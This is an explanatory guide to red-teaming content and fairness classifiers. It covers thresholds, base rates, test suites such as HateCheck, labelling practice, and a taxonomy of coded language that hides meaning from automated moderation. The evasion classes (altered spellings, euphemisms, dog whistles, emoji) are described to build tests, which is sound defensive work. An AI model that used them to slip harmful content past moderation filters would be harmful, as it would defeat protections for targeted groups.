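# Red-teaming deployed content and fairness classifiers with boundary cases and coded language

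## What these classifiers do and why ordinary test scores mislead

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a given rule, such as a ban on hate speech or threats. Social media platforms run these models on posts, comments and advertisements, and AI companies run them on chatbot users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Human reviewers could read only a small fraction of this content, so a classifier usually scores it before any person looks at it.

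Red-teaming a classifier means deliberately searching for content that it gets wrong. Testers rely on boundary cases and coded language. Boundary cases lie close to the line that a policy draws, on either side of it, such as a news report that quotes a slur or an insult that stops just short of a threat. Coded language hides its meaning from outsiders or machines, while the intended readers can still understand it. A classifier has usually done well on a standard test before it is red-teamed, and the main reason to red-team it is that such a result proves little.

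### From score to action

The model takes in text and computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each rule. Software then compares each score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system removes the post, holds it before publication, or queues it for human review. A platform can set more than one threshold for the same rule, so that a post scoring 0.98 is removed immediately and a post scoring 0.75 waits for a reviewer.

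A classifier's score can be far from the probability that a post is a violation. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a language model's toxicity scores on 142,658 comments with the share of human raters who found each comment toxic. Where the model gave a score of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters found the comment toxic. Engineers can correct some of this gap by rescaling the scores against labelled examples, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot make the model better at telling violations from permitted posts. A threshold of 0.9 therefore has no meaning on its own, and someone has to choose it by looking at the errors it produces on the service in question.

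A classifier's false positive rate is the share of permitted content it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of violating content it misses. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls the results over-moderation and under-moderation. Recall, the share of violations caught, is one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged content that actually breaks the rule. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts, and raising it does the opposite.

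Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, combines false flags and misses into one number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy, at 83% and 80%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while Qwen wrongly flagged 15% and missed 26%. A children's forum would be better served by Gemma, and a political discussion site by Qwen. At the extremes, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small open-weight models, but OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini also missed 19% of harmful items.

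Human review helps some models more than others. Hu simulated it by setting aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25% because it was confident in many of its wrong answers.

### Rare violations and precision

If 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, there are 5,000 violating posts and 995,000 permitted ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate sounds excellent. The table compares its results on that traffic with those on a test set that is half violations, keeping both error rates the same.

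| | Live traffic, 0.5% violating | Test set, 50% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 9,950 of 995,000 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 31% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.5% |

More than two in three of the classifier's flags on live traffic are mistakes. Its accuracy score doesn't show this, and a classifier that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.5%.

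The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all content that breaks the rule. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

At π = 0.5 the base rate cancels out, and precision is high for almost any small f. At π = 0.005 there are 199 permitted posts for each violating one, so f largely determines precision. To reach 90% precision on live traffic with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one permitted post in 2,000. On the half-and-half test set, that twentyfold improvement would raise precision only from 98.9% to 99.9%, and the entire difference would come from reducing the number of wrongly flagged posts from 50 to two or three.

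People who build classifiers already know this. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reported 82% precision and recall on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets, but cautioned that real traffic would probably contain thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. At a thousand to one, with the same error rates, fewer than one in 200 flagged tweets would be hateful.

A tester who knows the base rate can use the formula to predict precision, but the prediction holds only if the error rates carry over from the test set, and often they don't. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), which tested models on spotting bad practice in automated build scripts, used one model's benchmark error rates to predict 77.9% precision on a more realistic collection. Observed precision was 71.7%, because the false positive rate had risen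 from 9.5% to 14.9%.

The best public evidence on hate speech in real traffic comes from Twitter. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hate speech, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. They then tested publicly available classifiers using average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds. It was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the datasets academics normally use, and 87.2% on *HateCheck*, a suite of short test cases by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020).

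Some of that collapse comes from the base rates alone. A model that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so about 69% on the English *HateCheck* and under 1% on the tweets. The classifiers did much better than chance on real traffic, but they were still far too error-prone to remove posts without human review. Many of the errors were rude posts that attacked no protected group, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring posts. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English ones in a day. So few of the sampled tweets were hateful (31 in the Kenyan set) that the figures for single countries are shaky, and platforms have private models and data that Tonneau and colleagues could not test. However, *NaijaHate* (2024) also found a large gap in base rates, with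 hate speech making up 0.16% of Nigerian tweets but 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets.

Facebook's figures are of the same order. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) notes that hate speech accounted for only 0.02% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022, yet Meta took down over 13.5 million pieces of it that quarter.

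Meta also reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are correct, compared with 31% in the worked example, but Meta's figure covers finished enforcement, including decisions by human reviewers, rather than a classifier's raw flags. It also averages over every kind of rule. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so an overall figure mostly describes spam. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision by re-checking samples of content it has already acted on, so the figure doesn't measure violations that stayed up.

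An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the company's mistakes at about one in ten removals and at fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second is bound to be small because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

### Why held-out data flatters a model

Developers normally collect a dataset, train a classifier on most of it and test it on the held-out remainder. The test posts are new to the model, but they came from the same searches as the training posts, often from the same authors, and the same people labelled them. Any quirks in how the posts were collected or labelled therefore appear in both parts, and a model that has learned those quirks scores higher on the test because of them.

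Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, analysed a dataset of 16,165 tweets that was then the most popular in the field. Its creators had searched for terms likely to appear near abuse, and many of the results were sexist remarks about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with the abusive label. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% abusive.

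A model could also do well on that dataset by learning how three people write, because one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 80.5 out of 100 in held-out testing, but between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

Labels add their own bias. In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, Wich, Widmer and colleagues trace it to annotators' subjective perception and the difficulty of the task. If annotators tend to mark a dialect as rude, the model learns to do the same, and its mistakes are scored as correct because the held-out labels share the bias.

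The standard remedy is to test on somebody else's dataset. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed studies that had done so and found that well-regarded models lost around 30 points of F1. That probably overstates their weakness, since datasets also define hate speech differently, and a model can lose points for applying the definition it was trained on. The error analyses in the review are harder to attribute to differing definitions. In one, rare and unknown words appeared in 30% of the false negatives on Wikipedia comments and 43% of those on Twitter. Obfuscated spellings fall into this class. Code words pose a different problem, because the word may be common and only its hateful sense unfamiliar.

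Large language models can classify posts without any of these training sets, so they may not have the football problem. Tonneau and colleagues tested two, which did worse on the random tweets than the best purpose-trained classifiers in most of the languages, though both were small models from 2024.

A bigger held-out set would not help much, because it would mostly contain the same kinds of examples. Testers add boundary cases because ordinary samples contain few of them, and because they distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that has learned only the vocabulary. Contrast cases do this most clearly. The tester makes a minimal change to a violating example so that it becomes permitted, or the reverse, and a model that relies on keywords gives both versions the same answer. Coded language has to come from outside the dataset because much of it did not exist when the data was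 collected.

### Red-teaming, benchmarking and auditing

People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has reservations about the term. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports that some experts consider feeding awkward prompts to a language model closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the older cybersecurity sense, where a team plays the attacker.

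In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, changing them as they learn, and produce a list of failures. Benchmarking scores a classifier on a fixed set of examples so that it can be compared with other classifiers or other versions of itself. In an audit, an outsider checks the classifier against a stated standard, such as a company's published policy or a legal duty. The same post can be used in all three, but the resulting numbers are not interchangeable. If red-teamers get 40 of 100 posts past a classifier, that doesn't mean its false negative rate is 40%, because they were looking for posts that would get past it.

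### Two senses of fairness

A fairness classifier flags biased or discriminatory content, such as a housing advertisement that excludes applicants of one religion. This task is separate from whether the classifier's own errors fall evenly on different groups of people, which is a concern for every classifier, including a spam filter.

An average can easily hide a classifier's poor performance on one group. In the worked example, suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 violating posts attack women and 1,000 attack disabled people. A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks on women and 70% of the attacks on disabled people misses 200 attacks on women and 300 on disabled people, yet its overall recall is 90%. False positives can be just as uneven across groups. Hartmann and colleagues, who audited five commercial moderation services, treat hate speech as an act of discrimination and describe how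 software built to detect it can silence the people it should protect by flagging African-American English or replies that argue against hate.

### Who runs the tests

Platforms and AI companies test their own classifiers with access to the model, live traffic and past decisions. Academic researchers and civil society groups mostly work from outside, submitting text and recording the output. They will lose one option when Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity, shuts down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have used the service for years as a common benchmark.

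Regulators mainly ask for statistics, such as the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports from the eight largest social media platforms against the Commission's instructions and 630 million records of individual moderation decisions. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports did not match the records they had submitted to the Commission's database.

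## Writing boundary cases from a policy and labelling them

Testers outside a platform rarely see its model or its traffic, but they can usually read its rules, which are enough to start building a test set. The tester splits the policy into clauses, works out what a classifier must do to apply each one, and writes short examples on both sides of its boundary. Other people then label the examples, which shows whether the policy leads to the labels the tester intended. The best-documented test set of this kind is *HateCheck*, by Röttger and colleagues, the suite on which classifiers did much better than on random tweets.

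### Splitting the policy into clauses

*HateCheck* defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. A post violates this rule only if it is abusive, its target is a protected group or a member of one, and membership is the reason for the abuse. A tester can therefore write a permitted case by breaking any one of these three conditions. Praise for immigrants breaks the first, abuse of artists breaks the second, and an insult that has nothing to do with the person's religion or race breaks the third. *HateCheck* has tests for all of these.

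Platform policies are harder to split because they have many exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the published policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 "atomic rules", each a single condition that a reviewer can check. Some rules describe the content, and others describe its setting or the purpose of sharing it. Two experts split each policy statement separately, and a third settled their differences. The team also recorded 92 links of four types between the rules, and each type suggests a different contrast case.

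| Link | How it works | Contrast case a tester could write |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | A ban applies only if a second condition holds, such as violent footage shared to celebrate the violence | The same footage with a caption mourning the victims |
| Override | An exception cancels a ban, such as footage shared to condemn the violence | The same footage without the condemnation |
| Threshold | One rule moves the line that another draws, for example by allowing content behind a warning screen | The same content with and without the screen |
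| Independent | Two rules both apply and neither affects the other | Versions that break only one of the two |

Lu and colleagues tested how well ten models that read images and text could work out these links from the policy wording. The best scored 64.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category, giving rare and common categories equal weight. Some models built for safety work scored below 7. A model that can't classify an exception might still apply it correctly, but the result is a good reason to write more cases for exceptions and conditions than for plain prohibitions.

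### From clauses to test cases

The next step is to list the abilities a classifier needs to apply the clauses. Each ability gets its own functional test, a set of cases that share one correct label and check only that ability. For example, recognising hate that contains swearing and not flagging harmless swearing are separate abilities.

Röttger and colleagues compiled 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that work on online hate. The research included error analyses which had found that models misread sentences such as "I don't hate trans people". Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had dealt with moderation systems for years and had themselves been targets of hate. Several complained that the systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes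 a hateful post to condemn it.

The authors then cut the list to 29 tests. Each test had to work on a single piece of English text, which ruled out images and conversations, and its cases had to have a clear correct label. Eighteen of the tests cover hateful content, from open threats to hate phrased as a question. The other 11 cover permitted content that resembles it, such as negated hate, counter-speech, reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use for themselves) and abuse aimed at objects. Every permitted case is a contrast case for a hateful one; for example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

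Most of the cases came from templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group or a slur. Filling the blanks for seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) turned 460 templates into 3,495 cases. Another 406 cases were written individually, for a total of 3,901. The average case is about nine words long.

Templates give every group the same number of cases. They also produce counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the group they mention, so any difference in results must come from the group's name. One classifier that Röttger and colleagues trained on a popular dataset of tweets labelled 35% of these cases correctly when they mentioned women and 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups.

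However, a template suite provides less evidence than its size suggests. The test for negated hate has 133 cases, which could come from as few as 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. A model that misclassifies one of those sentences will probably misclassify it for most of the groups, so the score's margin of error is closer to that of a 19-item test. A tester who wants more certainty about an ability should write new sentences before adding more groups.

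### Checking the labels

Ten trained annotators checked the *HateCheck* labels, with five reading each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 3,879 of the 3,901 cases. *HateCheck* discarded the other 22, along with every case made from the same templates, because deleting only the disputed cases would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. That removed 173 cases in total and left 3,728.

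The usual measure of agreement in such exercises is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone labelled at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. About 68% of the *HateCheck* cases were hateful, so pairs would agree roughly 57% of the time by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.93, which corresponds to about 97% agreement.

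### What the tests found

The table pairs hateful tests with permitted ones that use similar wording. It shows the share of correct answers from Google's Perspective, which Röttger and colleagues tested in December 2020 using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 50%. This share is the classifier's recall on a hateful test and one minus its false positive rate on a permitted test.

| Hateful test | Correct | Permitted test | Correct |
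|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred for a group | 98.6% | Positive statement about a group | 54.0% |
| Openly dehumanising statement | 98.6% | Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% |
| Negated positive statement, such as saying that a group's lives do not matter | 96.4% | Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | 3.8% |
| Hate using a slur | 66.0% | Reclaimed slur | 28.4% |
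| Hate using profanity | 100.0% | Harmless profanity | 98.0% |

Perspective could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing almost perfectly, as the last row shows, so it was not simply flagging rude words. Elsewhere it seems to have relied on particular words and phrases. It got only five of the 133 negated statements right, and it flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of three of the slurs. Over the whole suite, it was right on 89.5% of hateful cases and 48.2% of permitted ones.

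A high score on permitted cases means little unless the classifier also catches their hateful counterparts. SiftNinja, a commercial product tested a month later, scored 96.2% on negated hate, but it caught only 9% of the hateful cases in the suite, so it would have passed almost anything. Perspective's scores also depend on the 50% threshold, and the published figures don't show how a different threshold would have changed them.

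Nobody will be able to reproduce these scores once Perspective closes at the end of December. Its operators stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and, according to Perspective API, will not help users move to a replacement. The test suite can still be run on any other English-language classifier.

### Other languages

A test suite has to be adapted to each new language because literal translation is not enough. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) built versions in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in all. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapted the English cases, replacing idioms and slurs that made no sense in their language. The templates needed several kinds of blank because in German, for instance, the word for a group changes with gender, number and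 grammatical case. The protected groups also vary by language, and lower-caste people appear only in the Hindi version. The researchers dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. The suite therefore doesn't test whether a classifier can recognise a permitted use of a slur in any of the ten languages.

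The researchers trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech and tested it with the suite. Its macro-F1 was 84.7 on held-out Spanish data but 69.5 on the Spanish test suite. On the Hindi suite it was 58.1, and the model had no Hindi hate speech in its training data. The weak points were the same as in English. The model got fewer than half of the negated-hate cases right in every language, with a low of 10% in Hindi, and fewer than half of both kinds of counter-speech in eight of the ten languages. Other errors varied widely by language. The model accepted 81% of positive statements about protected groups in Italian but only 40% in Hindi. The comparison is inexact because the cases are not translations of one another, but a gap that large suggests that testing a multilingual classifier in one language is a poor way to predict its false positives in another.

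*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to cover, so the Philippine and Vietnamese versions include people living with HIV and the Thai version includes vulnerable workers. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, and native speakers corrected them. OpenAI's o3 (2025) did best, with F1 scores from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian, while DeepSeek's ranged from 66 to 77.

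The models again did worst on counter-speech, and negated hate also remained difficult. Even after Ng and colleagues trained the open models on local hate speech data, several got fewer than half of the counter-speech cases right. Much stronger models than o3 have appeared since, so the size of the problem may have changed, but by the time of these tests it had lasted more than four years and had appeared in 15 languages.

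Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 cases that were longer and more colloquial than the templates. Native speakers checked 400 of them and found that only 72% met the quality standard. The cases scored lowest on whether they tested the intended ability, with averages ranging from 0.47 out of 1 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. A case that tests the wrong ability can show that a classifier makes mistakes, but not which kind.

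### Applying a rule or recording an opinion

The three suites treated disputed cases differently. *HateCheck* required four in five annotators to agree and dropped the 4% of cases that fell short. Ng and colleagues kept a case only if all three annotators agreed with the intended label and none found a fault in the wording, and 17% of the cases they checked failed. *Multilingual HateCheck* had more disagreement than the English original but discarded nothing, because language experts reviewed the disputes and concluded that most came from annotators who had not followed the guidelines. The right way to treat disputed cases depends on why annotators disagree, which in turn depends on what the tester asked them to do.

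In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinion and the labels work like a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets mix the two, and so neither apply one standard nor measure a range of views.

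They showed the difference with an experiment on 200 tweets. Sixty people, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled every tweet as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second group applied detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
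|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 74% agreement is only slightly better than chance, since a kappa of 0.20 implies that random labelling would have produced about 67%. The most useful result for testers is that people with a short definition agreed no more than people with none. Disagreement in both groups tended to fall on the same tweets, so the people with the definition were probably falling back on their own views. An outside tester who gives labellers a paragraph from a platform's public policy therefore risks mistaking their opinions for policy labels. The platform's own moderators may use much longer guidelines. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

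Testing whether a classifier enforces a policy requires prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels are better for finding out whether users would accept the classifier's decisions, or what the policy should say, but getting a representative picture of opinion can take dozens or even hundreds of people per example. Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under prescriptive labelling "a call to action", because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. With descriptive labels, a split vote may reflect an honest difference of belief, which kappa cannot distinguish from carelessness.

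In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found a problem with labelling each clause of a policy separately and letting software combine the answers. They invented four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments, each of which banned three features. Some participants saw an item and said whether each feature was present, without knowing about any rule. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

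People reported more violations when asked about features than when asked about the rule, even though the rule depended only on those features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Telling those asked about features what the judgement was for did not remove the gap. The effect is fairly small for text, but it makes labellers more likely to mark permitted content as a violation, and a classifier that correctly allows that content would then appear to have missed a violation. Testers can still use the policy's clauses to decide which cases to write, as long as they ask labellers whether the post breaks the policy.

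Language models can reduce the cost of labelling while human experts still decide the disputed cases. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each label every case twice, and sent a case to human experts if any of the four labels differed. Both models can make the same mistake, so the experts also audited 300 cases on which all four labels matched.

### Who should label reclaimed slurs and dialect

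Guidelines cannot settle every label, because labellers first have to understand the text. Röttger and colleagues (2021) cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and note that instructions aimed at the problem reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. The obvious remedy for dialect is to recruit labellers who speak it, because they are less likely to misread the words, which is an error under any policy.

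Reclaimed slurs are more difficult, since the question is whether a use is acceptable and to whom. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,822 posts about eight identity groups, each labelled by three members of the group discussed and three outsiders. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the insiders' labels should be the standard. By that standard, using outsiders' labels would produce extra false positives for some groups and extra misses for others. The posts were machine-generated, so the percentages may not carry over to posts written by people.

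Insiders may not agree with one another enough to serve as the standard. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to label 300 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement was low on every question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.33. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the post, assuming the author belonged to the group. Some of the disagreement came from differences in background knowledge. For example, two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about "a lemonade moment" because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

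Chance and colleagues take this as evidence that belonging to a community is not enough to produce a reliable standard. That seems right, but the low scores may result as much from the question as from the subject. The researchers gave their labellers no training or policy, and asked what they would personally want a moderation system to do. This is descriptive annotation, and the scores are close to the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues got from people giving their opinions on ordinary tweets. Because nobody applied a written rule on reclaimed slurs, the study can't show how far insiders would agree if they had one. The sample was also small, and came from professional networks for people in AI.

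Some disputes would remain even with a written rule. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of an Instagram post that showed slurs against LGBTQ+ Arabs. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) reports that the case led to a year of debate over whether the post had broken the hate speech policy, although the poster was Arab and had not meant to incite hatred.

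Chance and colleagues found that labellers often changed their answer depending on whether they imagined the author of a post as a member of the group. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of labellers who wanted the post reported was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. A test case with no information about its author may therefore have no correct label, even among people who agree on the rule. The tester can fix this by writing the author's identity into the text or supplying it alongside, then making a contrast case in which only the identity changes. If the deployed classifier never receives information about authors, retraining will not enable it to pass both cases.

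Insiders can therefore advise on what the rule should be, and their disagreements at that stage are worth recording. Once the rule is finished, they can apply it to the test cases, where knowing the language helps them read the text correctly.

### The cases that clear labels leave out

The most serious objection to *HateCheck* is that its near-perfect annotator agreement comes partly from selection. *HateCheck* leaves out humour because its interviewees and the literature did not agree on when a joke is hateful, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". It also leaves out anything that depends on the surrounding conversation, and the few remaining cases on which annotators disagreed were discarded. "I love immigrants" is worded much like hate speech, but anyone who understands the sentence would find it easy to label. A suite of such examples tests a model's language comprehension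 but leaves much of the policy's real boundary untested.

The untested part is large. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many disputes involved behaviour such as trolling, where the user's intention is hard to read from the post. Almost half of the disputes involved a decision by an automated tool, so classifiers already have to handle such cases. By comparison, fewer than one in 150 of the original *HateCheck* cases failed the agreement test. The two figures measure different things, since moderators deal with behaviour as well as text, but the gap is large enough to show how unusual the *HateCheck* cases are.

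This hardly mattered in 2020, because the classifiers were failing the easy cases. A system that flags "no Muslim deserves to die" has a serious fault regardless of how it handles jokes. The objection becomes stronger as models improve. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that a good score shows only the absence of one weakness, and a model that passed every test in the suite might still do badly on the posts that moderators argue about.

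Adding the disputed cases with a majority label would not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of all qualified labellers would call a certain post hateful. A panel of five would reach a majority for "hateful" only about 68% of the time. A model that always gave the label that most qualified labellers would choose would be marked wrong on roughly a third of such posts, purely because of who was on the panel. Differences between models on these cases would be mostly noise.

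Disputed cases can expose an unclear policy, and better guidelines can reduce disagreement without eliminating it. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators applied written guidelines to Bluesky posts. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, and by discussing them they settled 21 and improved the guidelines. With the new version, they agreed on every post in a set of safe ones but still disagreed on 163 posts from the moderated set and 120 that the dataset classes as near-moderated. Most of those disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

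A split vote alone doesn't show why annotators disagreed. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses the spread of annotators' ratings to choose which comments people should review first, but warns that a wide spread doesn't prove that a comment is ambiguous or that people's values differ. Someone has to read the disputed cases and sort them by cause. If a labeller made a mistake, the tester corrects the label and returns the case to the suite. If the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself, the case goes to whoever can rewrite the rule, and it becomes a usable test once they have decided.

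Other cases are unclear only because a fact is missing, and these can still be used to score a model. Lu and colleagues call a case "underdetermined" if some missing context could change the outcome, and they test models on each such case in two steps. The model first has to identify the case as underdetermined. It then receives the missing fact, such as whether the audience is children or the purpose is medical, and has to give the right answer. The best of the ten models had a macro-F1 of 64.5 on the first task. A hate speech suite could test conversational context in the same way, by placing one ambiguous reply under two different posts so that it breaks the rule in only one thread.

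Humour is harder to label, because people can know all the facts about a joke and still disagree. Lu and colleagues removed the cases that their experts could not resolve. A tester could instead keep them in a separate file, with every vote and the reason for the dispute, and leave them out of the score. *Multilingual HateCheck* comes close to this by publishing every annotator's label and marking the cases where the majority differed from the official answer, so that anyone who doubts those answers can recalculate the results without the marked cases.

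## Writing tests for coded language

A reader or classifier has to work out what a post in coded language means before applying any rule to it, whereas anyone who understands English can apply a hate speech rule to "I hate immigrants". To write a fair test, the tester needs to know how the code works, who is supposed to understand it, and what else the same words can mean.

### Who is supposed to understand

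People who use algospeak want ordinary readers to understand them and automated moderation to miss them. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) defines a euphemism as a term that replaces an offensive one and plays down its unpleasantness. Human readers usually understand a euphemism, but a classifier that relies on the blunter word may miss it.

A dog whistle sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second, often hateful, message to a small group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. The ordinary meaning lets the speaker deny the second.

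The intended audience of coded language affects who can label the test cases. Regular users of a platform can probably read its algospeak, but most people are poor at spotting dog whistles. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) showed 62 crowd workers a set of 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People who use a dog whistle could do better, but as Mendelsohn and colleagues point out, they have little reason to explain it to outsiders. The labellers therefore usually have to be specialists who study the group.

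### Eleven ways to hide a meaning

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, classify coded language by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it. They ignore the writer's purpose and the topic, so posts by a drug dealer and a support group can fall into the same class. They took candidate categories from six earlier taxonomies and from linguistic theory, revised them against real posts, and stopped when a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new class. The final taxonomy has 11 classes, divided into 33 more specific mechanisms.

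| Class | How a reader recovers the meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Recognises the word despite changed, hidden or added characters | "dr*g" for "drug" |
| Sound | Hears a similar-sounding word | "not see" for "Nazi" |
| Abbreviation | Expands initials or a shortened word | "DV" for domestic violence |
| Formal encoding | Reverses a fixed rule | Pig Latin |
| Reassigned words and numbers | Has learned the new meaning | "420" for cannabis |
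| Word-building | Spots the parts of an invented word | "covidiot" |
| Aliases | Identifies a person or company from a nickname or trait | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos |
| Circumlocution | Infers the subject from a vague or indirect phrase | "that kind of content" for pornography |
| Metaphor and association | Follows a resemblance or a link between two things | "snow" for cocaine |
| Emoji and symbols | Reads a picture as a thing, an action, a sound or a letter | An emoji in place of the verb "shoot" |
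| Switching language or script | Knows the other language or script | "muerte" for death |

A test set needs cases from every class of coded language because success on one class is weak evidence of success on another. For example, software can restore many altered spellings before the text reaches the classifier, but this doesn't help with a word that has been given a new meaning, since its spelling hasn't changed.

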